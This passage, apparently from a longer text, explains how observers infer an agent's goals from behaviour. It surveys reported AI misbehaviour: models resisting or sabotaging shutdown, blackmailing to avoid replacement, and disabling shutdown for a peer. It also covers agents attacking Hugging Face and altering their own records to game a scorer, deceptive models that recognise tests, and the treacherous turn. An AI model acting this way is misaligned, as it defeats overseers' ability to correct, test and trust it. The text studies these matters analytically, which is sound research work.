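They measure complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. If we have a program for a planner and reward that fit the policy, we can turn it into a program for the policy by adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. We can also build each degenerate pair by adding a short instruction to the policy's program. For the indifferent planner, the instruction is to ignore the reward and follow the policy. The degenerate pairs are therefore about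 as simple as any fitting pair can be.

Attributing a goal to an agent need not make the explanation of its behaviour simpler. Saying that an agent wants food takes far fewer words than listing what it does for ten thousand arrangements of doors, which is why goals are so useful for prediction. But the shortest program for the policy can save space in the same way, by working out where the food is and how to reach it. The indifferent planner can contain that whole program while the reward stays at zero. An observer who chose this explanation would predict the agent perfectly and conclude that it wanted nothing.

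How much Armstrong and Mindermann have proved depends on the computer language used to measure simplicity. A program's length varies between languages, and someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the sensible explanation. They therefore state their results about simplicity semi-formally, for a "reasonable" language, which they define as one where it never takes more than a little extra code to turn a fitting pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or to reverse both its planner and its reward. Given this definition, they prove that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest, and that reversing both parts of any pair gives one of similar complexity. They leave it to our judgment how little the extra code has to be.

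If each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's prior probability, an explanation ten bits shorter than its rival starts out 1,024 times as probable. But whether the program for wanting food is shorter than the one for avoiding it may depend on the programming language rather than the agent. For example, the language may have a shorter command for finding the largest number in a list than for finding the smallest.

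Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the account people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable account of a person has to describe many biases and how strong each one is. For example, an irrelevant number can affect how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds, so the policy alone may not contain enough information to pick out a reasonable account. The conjecture is plausible, but the argument doesn't depend on it entirely. Even if the reasonable account were the simplest, reversing its planner and reward would give an opposite account that was almost as simple.

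Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. If we also count how long a program takes to run, the indifferent planner does well, because it takes about as long as the policy. If we look for the simplest reward and ignore the planner, we get a reward of zero, and if we look for the simplest planner, we may get the greedy one. Some people have suggested that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs but allows mixtures of them, such as an agent that follows a fixed habit in some situations and is greedy in the rest.

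### Assuming that the agent is nearly rational

To get further, we have to assume something about the planner or the reward that we didn't learn from the policy. Most methods assume, as Baker and colleagues did, that the agent usually chooses well but sometimes makes random mistakes. An agent like that wouldn't keep going to the food unless it wanted food, so this assumption rules out the other two explanations of the doors.

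People make the same mistakes repeatedly. Suppose the steward sets out every Monday to inspect the dam but stops at an inn on the way and never gets there. A tenant thinks that a steward who cares more about the dam would stop with probability 0.1, and one who cares more about drinking with probability 0.9. If the tenant treats the Mondays as independent, five stops in five weeks give a likelihood ratio of 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1, in favour of drinking. But a steward who cares more about the dam but is bad at resisting temptation might also stop nine times out of ten, and the ratio would then be 1.

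Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman addressed this problem in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). According to Armstrong and Mindermann, they used Bayesian inference to identify particular biases and the agent's preferences at the same time. One of the biases was hyperbolic discounting, which makes people give too much weight to rewards that come soon. A tenant who allowed for this bias would have reason to think the steward wanted to reach the dam if he sometimes took a longer road that didn't pass the inn. But this approach works only if we have thought of the right bias, and people have many.

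We also need to describe the planner accurately. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that very small errors in this description can lead to very large mistakes about the reward. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order. For the usual planners, any error in the discount rate can lead to a distance of at least 0.5, which they consider very large.

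Suppose the steward's daily discount rate is 0.99, but a tenant thinks it is 0.98. The tenant infers a reward function that gives the steward 980 points for entering the orchard and takes away 1,000 for leaving the next day. At a rate of 0.98, the loss is worth 0.98 × 1,000 = 980 points on the day he enters, so the two cancel and including them doesn't change how well the reward function fits his behaviour. But at the steward's real rate, he would lose 10 points by visiting. If both numbers were a thousand times larger, he would lose 10,000, and the tenant might conclude that the steward wants above all to stay out of the orchard.

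They proved the same thing about errors in how acts lead to results. The tenant who didn't know about the steward's old map made this kind of error.

Small errors in estimating the policy can also be serious. Suppose an agent takes the food door 50.1% of the time, and after many observations we estimate 49.9%. If we assume that it takes the better door more often, we will get its preference backwards. Skalse and Abate's scale ignores how strong a preference is, so this mistake gets the worst possible score even though the agent hardly cares which door it takes.

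Misjudging how random the agent's choices are does no harm by this measure. If we know the full policy and think the agent is more careless than it is, we will overestimate the size of its rewards, but they will still rank the policies in the same order. The alien's reliability, β, mattered so much in the maze because we had seen only one act, and β determined how much weight to give it.

These results are about the worst case. A method that prefers small rewards would be unlikely to choose the enormous numbers for the orchard. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting which rewards we consider may avoid some of the errors, provided that we don't exclude the true one. They also think that weaker or more probabilistic standards might give better results. In their longer paper, they cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the planner led to large errors about the reward,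 but a more accurate model reduced them. Improving the model is therefore worthwhile, even though nobody can prove that a nearly correct one is good enough.

### Learning the planner, or sharing one

Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, an early version of the method started with a nearly rational planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour of an agent that made systematic mistakes. Another way to learn a planner is to study cases where we already know what the agent wants. If the tenants know that the steward wanted to catch the noon coach, they can learn how he deals with deadlines by watching when he leaves the house, and then use that to interpret what he does about the mill. But this requires that they already know some of his goals and that he plans the same way on both occasions. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and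 colleagues had significant practical difficulty learning the planner and the reward in separate steps.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour requires *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people judge what others want and when they make mistakes all the time, and often agree in these judgments. Since behaviour and simplicity aren't enough to produce those judgments, people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone.

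It is hard to say what justifies these assumptions. Natural selection doesn't rule out animals that hate food and plan perfectly badly, because such an animal would eat as well as any other and leave as many offspring. We each seem to know that we want dinner without watching ourselves eat it, which is a kind of evidence that an observer of behaviour doesn't have. But to use it for another agent, we have to assume that the agent is like us in this respect, and that is harder to defend the less the agent resembles us.

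### Looking inside the agent

If two explanations predict the same behaviour, we may be able to decide between them by examining how the agent works. This requires *white-box* access, which lets us follow the steps by which the agent decides. With *black-box* access, we can put the agent in any situation but see only what it does.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difference with a game of poker. Alice holds a full house, which will beat Bob unless he has the last two tens. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice can either fold or call, which means matching his bet so that they compare hands. She calls. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he has them. In this hand the two aims are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

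Suppose Alice is a computer program. In one version, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above a half. In the other, it estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if the chance is below a half. Someone who read the program could tell whether Alice wanted to win or lose, but only if the variable names were accurate. A variable called "chance of winning" might hold the chance of losing. To find out what it stood for, we would have to see what affected it and what it affected.

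White-box access can rule out some explanations. If we opened up the agent at the doors and found only a long list of situations with an act written beside each, we would have good reason to think it was following a habit. But suppose we found that it gave each door a number, always −1 for the food door and 0 for the other, and took the door with the lower number. We could say that these numbers are rewards, and that the agent hates food and plans so badly that it always picks the door it likes less. An engineer would probably say that they are costs, and that the agent likes food. Her reading is much more natural, but it rests on her assumption that an agent generally chooses what it prefers, not on anything in the program that we missed.

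We can make more assumptions of this kind about how the parts of an agent work. For example, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, so a part that changes with every new observation probably doesn't hold the preferences. Each assumption rules out some ways of labelling the parts. Nobody has shown how many assumptions it would take to leave only one sensible labelling, or whether a human brain divides neatly enough for there to be one.

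## Inferring what AI systems aim at from what they do

The tenants can only observe what the steward happens to do, but researchers who study AI systems can change one thing about the situation, run the system again and see whether it behaves differently. Such experiments can't rule out any goal on their own, because any goal provably fits any behaviour under some planner. But if we assume that a system that skilfully gets past obstacles is pursuing a goal, usually only a few goals are plausible, and we can look for a situation where they would lead to different behaviour.

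### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play it, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The game generates its own levels, so the program couldn't succeed by memorising a series of moves. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the program became good at reaching it.

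The program appeared to be aiming for the coin until the researchers put the coin in random places. It then still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but seems to pursue a different goal from the one its trainers rewarded.

In the training levels, a program that aimed for the coin and one that aimed to go right would have done the same thing. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations was 1 for each level, so an observer would have learned no more about the program's aim from a hundred thousand levels than from one. Once the coin is placed elsewhere, a few levels are enough. Suppose a program that aims for the coin would get it in 95% of the new levels, and one that just runs right would bump into it in half of them. If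 the program gets the coin in five of ten levels, the odds shift by a factor of about 4,000 towards running right.

Like the observer, the training process had no way to distinguish the two goals, because reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end both earned the full reward in every level. Langosco and colleagues suggest that programs tend to learn whichever goal is easier to learn, and going right seems easier than recognising a coin.

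To judge whether a program aims at the coin, we need to know how often it would reach the coin by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained program got the coin in 59.1% of the levels where the coin's position was random, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference may only mean that the trained program was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Going right is still not the only goal that could explain this behavior, because the coin had always been beside a wall and the program might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The program reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. But another part of the program, which estimates how much reward is coming, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The part that chose the moves and the part that estimated reward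 seem to have learned different goals, neither of which was the coin.

In another of their games, the program earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was a good way to open more chests. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the program went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Collecting keys had apparently become an end for the program rather than just a means of opening chests.

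Randomly placing the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that a program trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also went for coins elsewhere. This supports the diagnosis that the original training levels were consistent with more than one goal. But a trainer has to think of moving the coin to use this remedy. A program trained on a yellow coin may still have learned to chase anything yellow, and nobody will find out until they show it another yellow object.

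### Why some models interfered with being shut down

Large language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text in response to a *prompt*, the text a person gives them. Their goals are harder to work out than those of a game-playing program, partly because the prompt usually gives them a goal. In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that some language models had interfered with a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a set of maths problems.

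The models may have aimed to survive, or they may have aimed to finish the maths, as the user had asked, which they couldn't do after being shut down. Staying switched on is an end on the first explanation and only a means on the second.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to distinguish between these explanations by changing the instructions in a similar test. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they describe running each version 1,000 times with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. They counted the model as complying only if it immediately took the step that would shut it down.

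| What the model was told | How often it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning came, partway through the maths | 7% |
| In advance, that it might get a shutdown warning and must comply | 84% |
| In advance, that complying mattered more than any other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had finished the maths | 100% |

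The 7% figure makes the resistance look worse than it was, because the researchers counted a model as not complying if it tried to save its work or hand in its answers early, whereas Palisade had counted only successful sabotage.

A model that strongly wanted to survive should have resisted both when it learned that it would be wiped and after it finished the maths. Gemini didn't resist in either case, and neither did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs of each version. The results fit the explanation that the models were trying to finish the task and didn't know which instruction took priority.

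These results are much weaker evidence against a mild wish to survive. A steward who dislikes visitors will still show them round politely if the owner has ordered him to, so we can infer from his politeness that he obeys orders, but very little about how he feels about visitors. The DeepMind researchers likewise think their results don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, and that this test is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

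Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, with different results. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, stricter wording mostly reduced the resistance but didn't end it, and xAI's Grok 4 resisted more often, with its rate rising from 93% to 97%. Palisade's researchers considered a survival drive and ambiguous instructions, and said these couldn't be the whole explanation. Their fuller account, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. It reports that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which sets the general rules for a conversation, than in the user's message.

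The DeepMind researchers then tried Palisade's wording in their own test and found that it worked less well than theirs. They took this as further evidence that the models were responding to wording. That may be right for Gemini, but if someone can blame any remaining resistance on unclear wording, no result could count in favour of a survival drive. Grok 4's results are also hard to explain this way, because removing an ambiguity shouldn't make a model resist more. However, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that most of Palisade's results for the other twelve models could reasonably count as evidence against widespread resistance.

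A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that the researchers had addressed the wrong concern. Staying switched on is useful for almost any task, so a system that reasons well will tend to resist shutdown whatever its goal is, unless someone thinks to forbid it. One of the researchers replied that a goal a model takes from its prompt is importantly different from one it carries between situations. We can remove the first kind by rewriting the prompt. This is close to the distinction between an end and a character. The commenter may still be right that a system that resists shutdown to complete its task is dangerous, even if it would accept shutdown at other times.

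Another commenter pointed to an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which most models still resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced after the conflict was removed. Nobody had given them an explicit goal, and the system due to replace them had the same aims as they did. Anthropic suspected several causes, including a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about what the company in the scenario needed, and doubt that the situation was real.

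The disagreement continued in 2026. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no sabotage for self-preservation once prompts no longer stressed the importance of the model's goal. But Song, a researcher on a rival team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz, said her team's prompts had never contained such language. In 99.7% of her team's trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for another model after good interactions with it. Self-preservation doesn't obviously explain this, since Gemini was protecting another model. The two teams' results don't contradict each other, because the teams tested the models in different situations. It would help if each team ran the other's scenario with its own prompts.

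### A warning from research on apes

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, is repeating mistakes from 1970s research on whether apes could master human language. They say the ape researchers were too ready to see human traits in other agents, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for.

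This criticism applies only partly to the shutdown experiments. Palisade ran many trials, and the DeepMind researchers changed the instructions systematically and included a version with no conflict between goals. But the criticism about theory still applies, because nobody had stated in advance how often a model with a survival drive would resist under each set of instructions. The two sides hadn't agreed on either of the likelihoods in the likelihood ratio that Bayes' rule uses, so they could draw different conclusions from similar results.

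*Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts much of this kind of criticism. It says that many experiments lack hypotheses and are too unlike real use, and that they may show only that a model can scheme when someone deliberately prompts it to, not that it tends to. Even so, it maintains that the research has found concerning behaviour that could become catastrophic as people deploy more capable models.

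The distinction between being able to scheme and tending to scheme is a good one, since a steward who could forge a signature isn't necessarily a forger. It also explains why the paper looks for incidents outside the laboratory. If a model deceives a user who never asked it to, the experimenter's prompt can't be the cause. But nobody can rerun these incidents with one thing changed, as they could in an experiment, and a collection of them can be criticized as anecdotal. We also need to know how many conversations had no such incident.

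### Looking for a motive at Hugging Face

One incident left far better evidence than most. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. An automated scorer would mark the test. An obvious explanation is that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

Investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research concluded instead that the agents seem to have been mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by the agents, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked.

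The strongest evidence is that the agents had already been able to produce the correct answers for more than two days before the attack began, so stealing them would have gained little. But the agents believed that the scorer would also read a record of their work and disqualify anyone who hadn't found the answer in the intended way. Many were also convinced that their tasks were impossible, so they had no legitimate method to record. The attack grew out of projects they had already started for fooling the scorer. The agents' interest in Hugging Face fell sharply the next day, which METR thinks was partly because many of their runs ended and partly because they had learned nothing useful about scoring.

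In fact, the scorer didn't check the agents' methods. Someone who knew this but didn't know what the agents believed might have reasoned that the agents already had everything they needed to pass, so they must have been after something else. A tenant who doesn't know about the steward's old map makes the same mistake at the ford. Here the investigators could correct the mistake because the agents had written down their false belief.

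Understanding the scorer was only a means, and what the agents ultimately wanted is less clear. Each may have wanted a passing mark for itself, but some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances and would give the others useful information. This looks like a sacrifice, though often a small one, because the agents who recruited volunteers looked for those with little of their budget left, and told some that they had nothing to lose because they expected to be disqualified anyway. METR reports that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the research would be widely useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". So some agents may have joined the attack for reasons other than its purpose.

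The evidence also has gaps. The investigators had six days and far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the investigated agents' communication was missing, some of those agents had altered parts of their own records, and the investigators couldn't question the main model involved. They also didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. We would need to answer those questions to infer the agents' character from their aims that week.

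### Measuring how hard a system tries

If a system fails to reach a goal, it may not have been trying, or it may not have been good enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved if it had made full use of its abilities. Their measure is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

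A model that chooses at random scores 0, and one that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if those abilities are poor. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 centimetres, full use of its abilities would give 17, and its towers average 16.5. Its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues tested a model's abilities separately to find out what they allow it to do. In the tower task, the model could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of about 10%. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its mistakes. From these they calculated how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully when building.

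Researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, running each 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but started building instead. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results but didn't bring them up to what its abilities allowed.

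The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, so the measure seems to capture something fairly stable about them. But it covers only the goal in the prompt. Training may also have taught a model to keep its answers short or to finish quickly, and a low score might mean that it was pursuing one of those goals instead. Likewise, if the steward inspects the dam hastily, he may be lazy, or he may be hurrying to a sick tenant. Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025, and much more capable models have since replaced the ones they used.

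Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for signs of a competing goal by asking GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, to find its way to a target square on a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the target and not to incidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target every time.

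Then they removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In a third set of grids, two equally short routes led to the target, and one passed over a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, though about half would be expected if it had no preference. It reached the target in 71% of runs, compared with 76% on the same grids without a key, but with only a hundred pairs of runs that difference could easily be chance.

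The model may pursue keys for their own sake, as the program with the chests seemed to, or it may aim only to reach the target and mistakenly believe that the key will help. The researchers could test this by telling it that the key opens nothing. If it then stopped making detours, the mistaken belief would be the better explanation.

### Recovering the reward

Companies often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a program called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Inverse reinforcement learning can help an outsider who sees only the finished model's answers work out what the training rewarded, because in this case the outsider knows roughly how training turned the reward into behaviour.

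In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to avoid toxic language, then tried to reconstruct the reward by comparing the models' outputs from before and after the training. Because they knew the original reward, they could check the result. The reconstructed reward correctly sorted toxic from harmless sentences 84% of the time for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. When they used it to retrain the smaller model from the same starting point, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward.

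But the researchers helped the method a lot by choosing pairs in which the earlier output was toxic and the later one was not, so they had already specified which difference to look for. Someone investigating an unfamiliar model wouldn't know whether to sort its answers by toxicity, flattery or length.

For the smaller model, Joselowitz and colleagues also found eight versions of the reward that sorted sentences about equally well. Some mostly penalised toxic sentences, while others mostly rewarded harmless ones. They regard this as a strength, because people can choose the version that suits their purpose. That is reasonable for training another model, but we still can't tell which reward shaped the smaller model.

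Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use a method that doesn't require anyone to name the relevant difference first. They assume that training multiplies the probability of each answer by an amount that depends on its reward R, so that for any one question

R = β × log(probability after training / probability before) + a constant

Here β measures how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If training raises the probability of one answer from 2% to 8% and leaves another at 2%, the first answer's reward must be higher by β × log 4, or about 1.39β. As with the agent choosing between two doors, the constant is unknown but does not affect which answer the reward favours.

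The rewards that Beigi and colleagues reconstructed had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. When they compared answers from models trained on the reconstructed rewards with answers from the original models, each won about half the time. They accept that several rewards can produce the same behaviour, and aim only to find one that explains how training changed the model.

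An explanation of that change may still fail in new situations. Someone who reconstructed the reward in CoinRun from the training levels alone might have concluded that it was for reaching the right-hand end, which would have matched the true reward in every level they had seen. A similar problem could arise with a language model if the longer answers in the sample were also the more accurate ones. To find out whether the model had learned to favour length or accuracy, someone would have to ask it questions whose accurate answers are short.

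## Whether good conduct under test shows good goals, and what inspection adds

Researchers could learn about the CoinRun program's goal by moving the coin, because the program could not detect the test. A steward is harder to test. If he hears that the owner is coming to inspect the estate, he has a reason to mend the roofs and be civil to the tenants whether or not he cares about them, so the owner will learn very little from the mended roofs.

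### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the same problem for AI in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage also published online as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He imagines years in which AI systems become both more capable and safer. Self-driving cars crash less often as they get smarter, and people who predicted disaster keep turning out to be wrong. Researchers then build a system with general intelligence and test it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no harm. The more intelligent they make it, the better it behaves, so they let it out, and it turns against them.

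A system whose goals conflict with ours has reason to cooperate only while people are strong enough to stop it. Bostrom calls its later turn against them the *treacherous turn*. Good behavior before that point doesn't show that a system has good goals, because a system with bad goals would behave the same way. Bostrom argues that greater intelligence makes a system safer only up to a point, after which it makes the system more dangerous.

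He warns against understanding the idea too narrowly. For example, a system might have no reason to preserve itself if it expected its programmers to replace it with another that had similar goals. So even if a very capable system allowed itself to be shut down, as Gemini did when its instructions were clear, that wouldn't prove its goals were harmless.

The turn can also begin without deceit. Suppose a system's goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving useful answers, being pleasant and earning money. Later it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. The sponsor understood the system's goal, which hasn't changed, but he wrongly predicted what the system would do because he didn't know what means it would discover.

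### Danaher's parallel

One response to this pessimism is to test the system repeatedly in a realistic simulation and release it only if it always behaves well. The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), points out that this reasoning has the same form as Rowe's argument about the fawn. The tester infers that a system is benevolent because it seems benevolent, just as Rowe inferred that suffering is pointless because it seems pointless. Skeptical theists reject Rowe's inference on the grounds that God knows far more than we do, and Bostrom rejects the tester's on the grounds that a very intelligent system may have a longer plan than we can follow.

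Danaher thinks the parallel holds, though he admits that the cases differ. Believers think God has unlimited intelligence and power, whereas an AI system would only have much more than we do. They also think God made everything, so everything we see is some evidence about him, but we could judge an AI system only by its conduct. Skeptical theists defend their belief that God is good despite apparent evil, while Bostrom argues that we should fear harm from an AI system even if it seems good. Belief in God also affects what people think about nearly everything, but Bostrom's suspicion applies only to AI.

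Danaher also doubts that any amount of testing would satisfy Bostrom, who raises the treacherous turn against one proposal after another for controlling AI. If testing can never reassure us, it is hard to say where suspicion should stop. Critics of skeptical theism say it would paralyse anyone who took it seriously. A believer who found a child tied to a tree and bleeding couldn't rule out that rescuing her would frustrate some greater good. Danaher sees a similar problem in Bostrom's view. A system that can hide its intentions can presumably hide its intelligence too, so for all we know some existing system is already hiding both and waiting to act. His examples in 2015 were Google's self-driving car and Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer.

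Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from this and doesn't choose between them. One is that Bostrom's idea is absurd and he should abandon or revise it, because it would stop engineers from making a kind of inference that has served them well for years. Danaher compares it to Hume's argument that past sunrises don't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which everyone sensibly ignores in daily life. On this view, AI might still be dangerous, but we should go on testing it carefully and trusting the results.

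The other conclusion is that Bostrom is right about what such a system could do, and therefore isn't worried enough. On this view, we should stop all research on AI and hope that nothing we have built has already made the turn. Pointing to the benefits of AI wouldn't help, because we couldn't tell whether a system that benefits us now would go on doing so. Danaher thinks his point about the creator makes this conclusion more persuasive for AI than for God, since a few observations in an artificial setting support weaker inferences than a whole universe does.

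The comparison with Hume doesn't work because the sun doesn't rise to win our trust, while a system that wants people to release it has a motive to behave well in tests. Bostrom identifies this motive, whereas skeptical theists say only that God may have some reason we can't think of. Bostrom claims that a system with bad goals would probably behave well in tests too, and researchers can look for evidence about that. They can also rerun an AI system with one thing changed or examine how it works inside, which nobody can do with God.

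### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system with good goals behaves well in every test, while one with bad goals does so in seven tests out of ten. A single pass then favours good goals by 1/0.7, or about 1.4 to 1. If the results are independent, twenty passes favour them by about 1,250 to 1. But they aren't independent if the bad system understands what is going on. Let *a* be the probability that a bad system recognises all the tests and behaves well throughout. After *n* passes, the likelihood ratio in favour of good goals is

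1 / [a + (1 − a) × 0.7ⁿ]

However many tests the system passes, this ratio can't rise above 1/a.

| Probability that a bad system recognises the tests | Ratio after 1 pass | Ratio after 20 passes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1,253 | None |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 93 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.03 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Neither of Danaher's conclusions follows from this. The computer in a 2015 self-driving car could steer but almost certainly couldn't plan a deception, so it belongs at or very near the top of the table. Engineers could trust its test results without denying that a very different system might deceive them.

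In the bottom row, good conduct under test barely changes the odds, in either direction, that a system has good goals. Whether people should stop building such systems then depends on how probable bad goals were before the tests and how much harm they could do. Bostrom's case for alarm depends on separate arguments, such as his argument that almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence. The treacherous turn only explains why good test results might not rebut them.

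A system might also recognise some tests and miss others. Suppose a bad system spots each test with probability 0.8, independently of the rest, and behaves as before when it misses one. It then passes each test with probability 0.94. Twenty passes favour good goals by only about 3.4 to 1, but a hundred favour them by nearly 500 to 1. So testers who run enough tests can still learn a lot about a system that usually recognises them, provided it misses tests at random. If it misses only one kind of test, they have to include that kind.

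### Test awareness in current models

Researchers have begun to measure *test awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is evaluating it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) traces the first reports to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which speculated partway through a task that somebody had added part of its prompt "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about evaluations in up to a third of its test runs for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote such thoughts rose from 20% to 80% over its training.

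These figures count only what the models wrote. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but their behavior doesn't clearly suggest that they failed to notice them. Li and colleagues therefore showed twelve models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 pieces of real use and asked them to judge which were which. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, at 0.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.89. For Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest model tested from each company scored higher than its older ones.

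The models recognised tests fairly well, but they also mistook a lot of real use for testing. In a separate experiment, six models judged real coding sessions to be tests about half the time. A bad system that made the same mistake and behaved well whenever it suspected a test would also behave well in much of its real work. This would limit the harm it did, but also give people more reason to trust it.

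Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they wonder about it unprompted or act on it. They treat their scores as an upper limit, because a model that can't spot a test when asked probably won't do so spontaneously. But this assumes the model answers honestly, which they say nobody has tested. A system that wanted to conceal its awareness would have a reason to say that a test was real use, so a low score is reassuring only if we already have some grounds for trusting the system.

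Other experiments suggest that awareness of being tested does affect conduct. Li and colleagues cite several in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to test awareness and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. This doesn't show that the models had bad goals, since a good steward may also tidy his desk when he knows the owner is visiting. But it does mean that conduct in a test can be a poor guide to conduct elsewhere.

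Bad conduct in a test can also mislead us. A model may behave worse when it thinks it is in a simulation and nothing real is at stake, just as a kind man may bluff ruthlessly at cards when he is playing for matchsticks. And models don't always behave well when they know they are being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that a scorer would mark their work.

### What a search that finds nothing is worth

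If a good system and a bad one behave alike in ordinary tests, unusual questions may still reveal a difference. The model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, may also reveal one. Someone has to interpret these numbers, but they can be evidence for one goal over another without proving either.

How much we can learn from an audit that finds nothing depends on how reliably it would have found a bad goal. Wykstra made the same point with the example of a doctor who looks at a needle and sees no bacteria. Researchers measure this reliability by hiding something in a model and seeing whether other people can find it.

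Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game of this kind at Anthropic in 2025. They trained a model with the objective of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in ways its trainers didn't intend, and trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three of them found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

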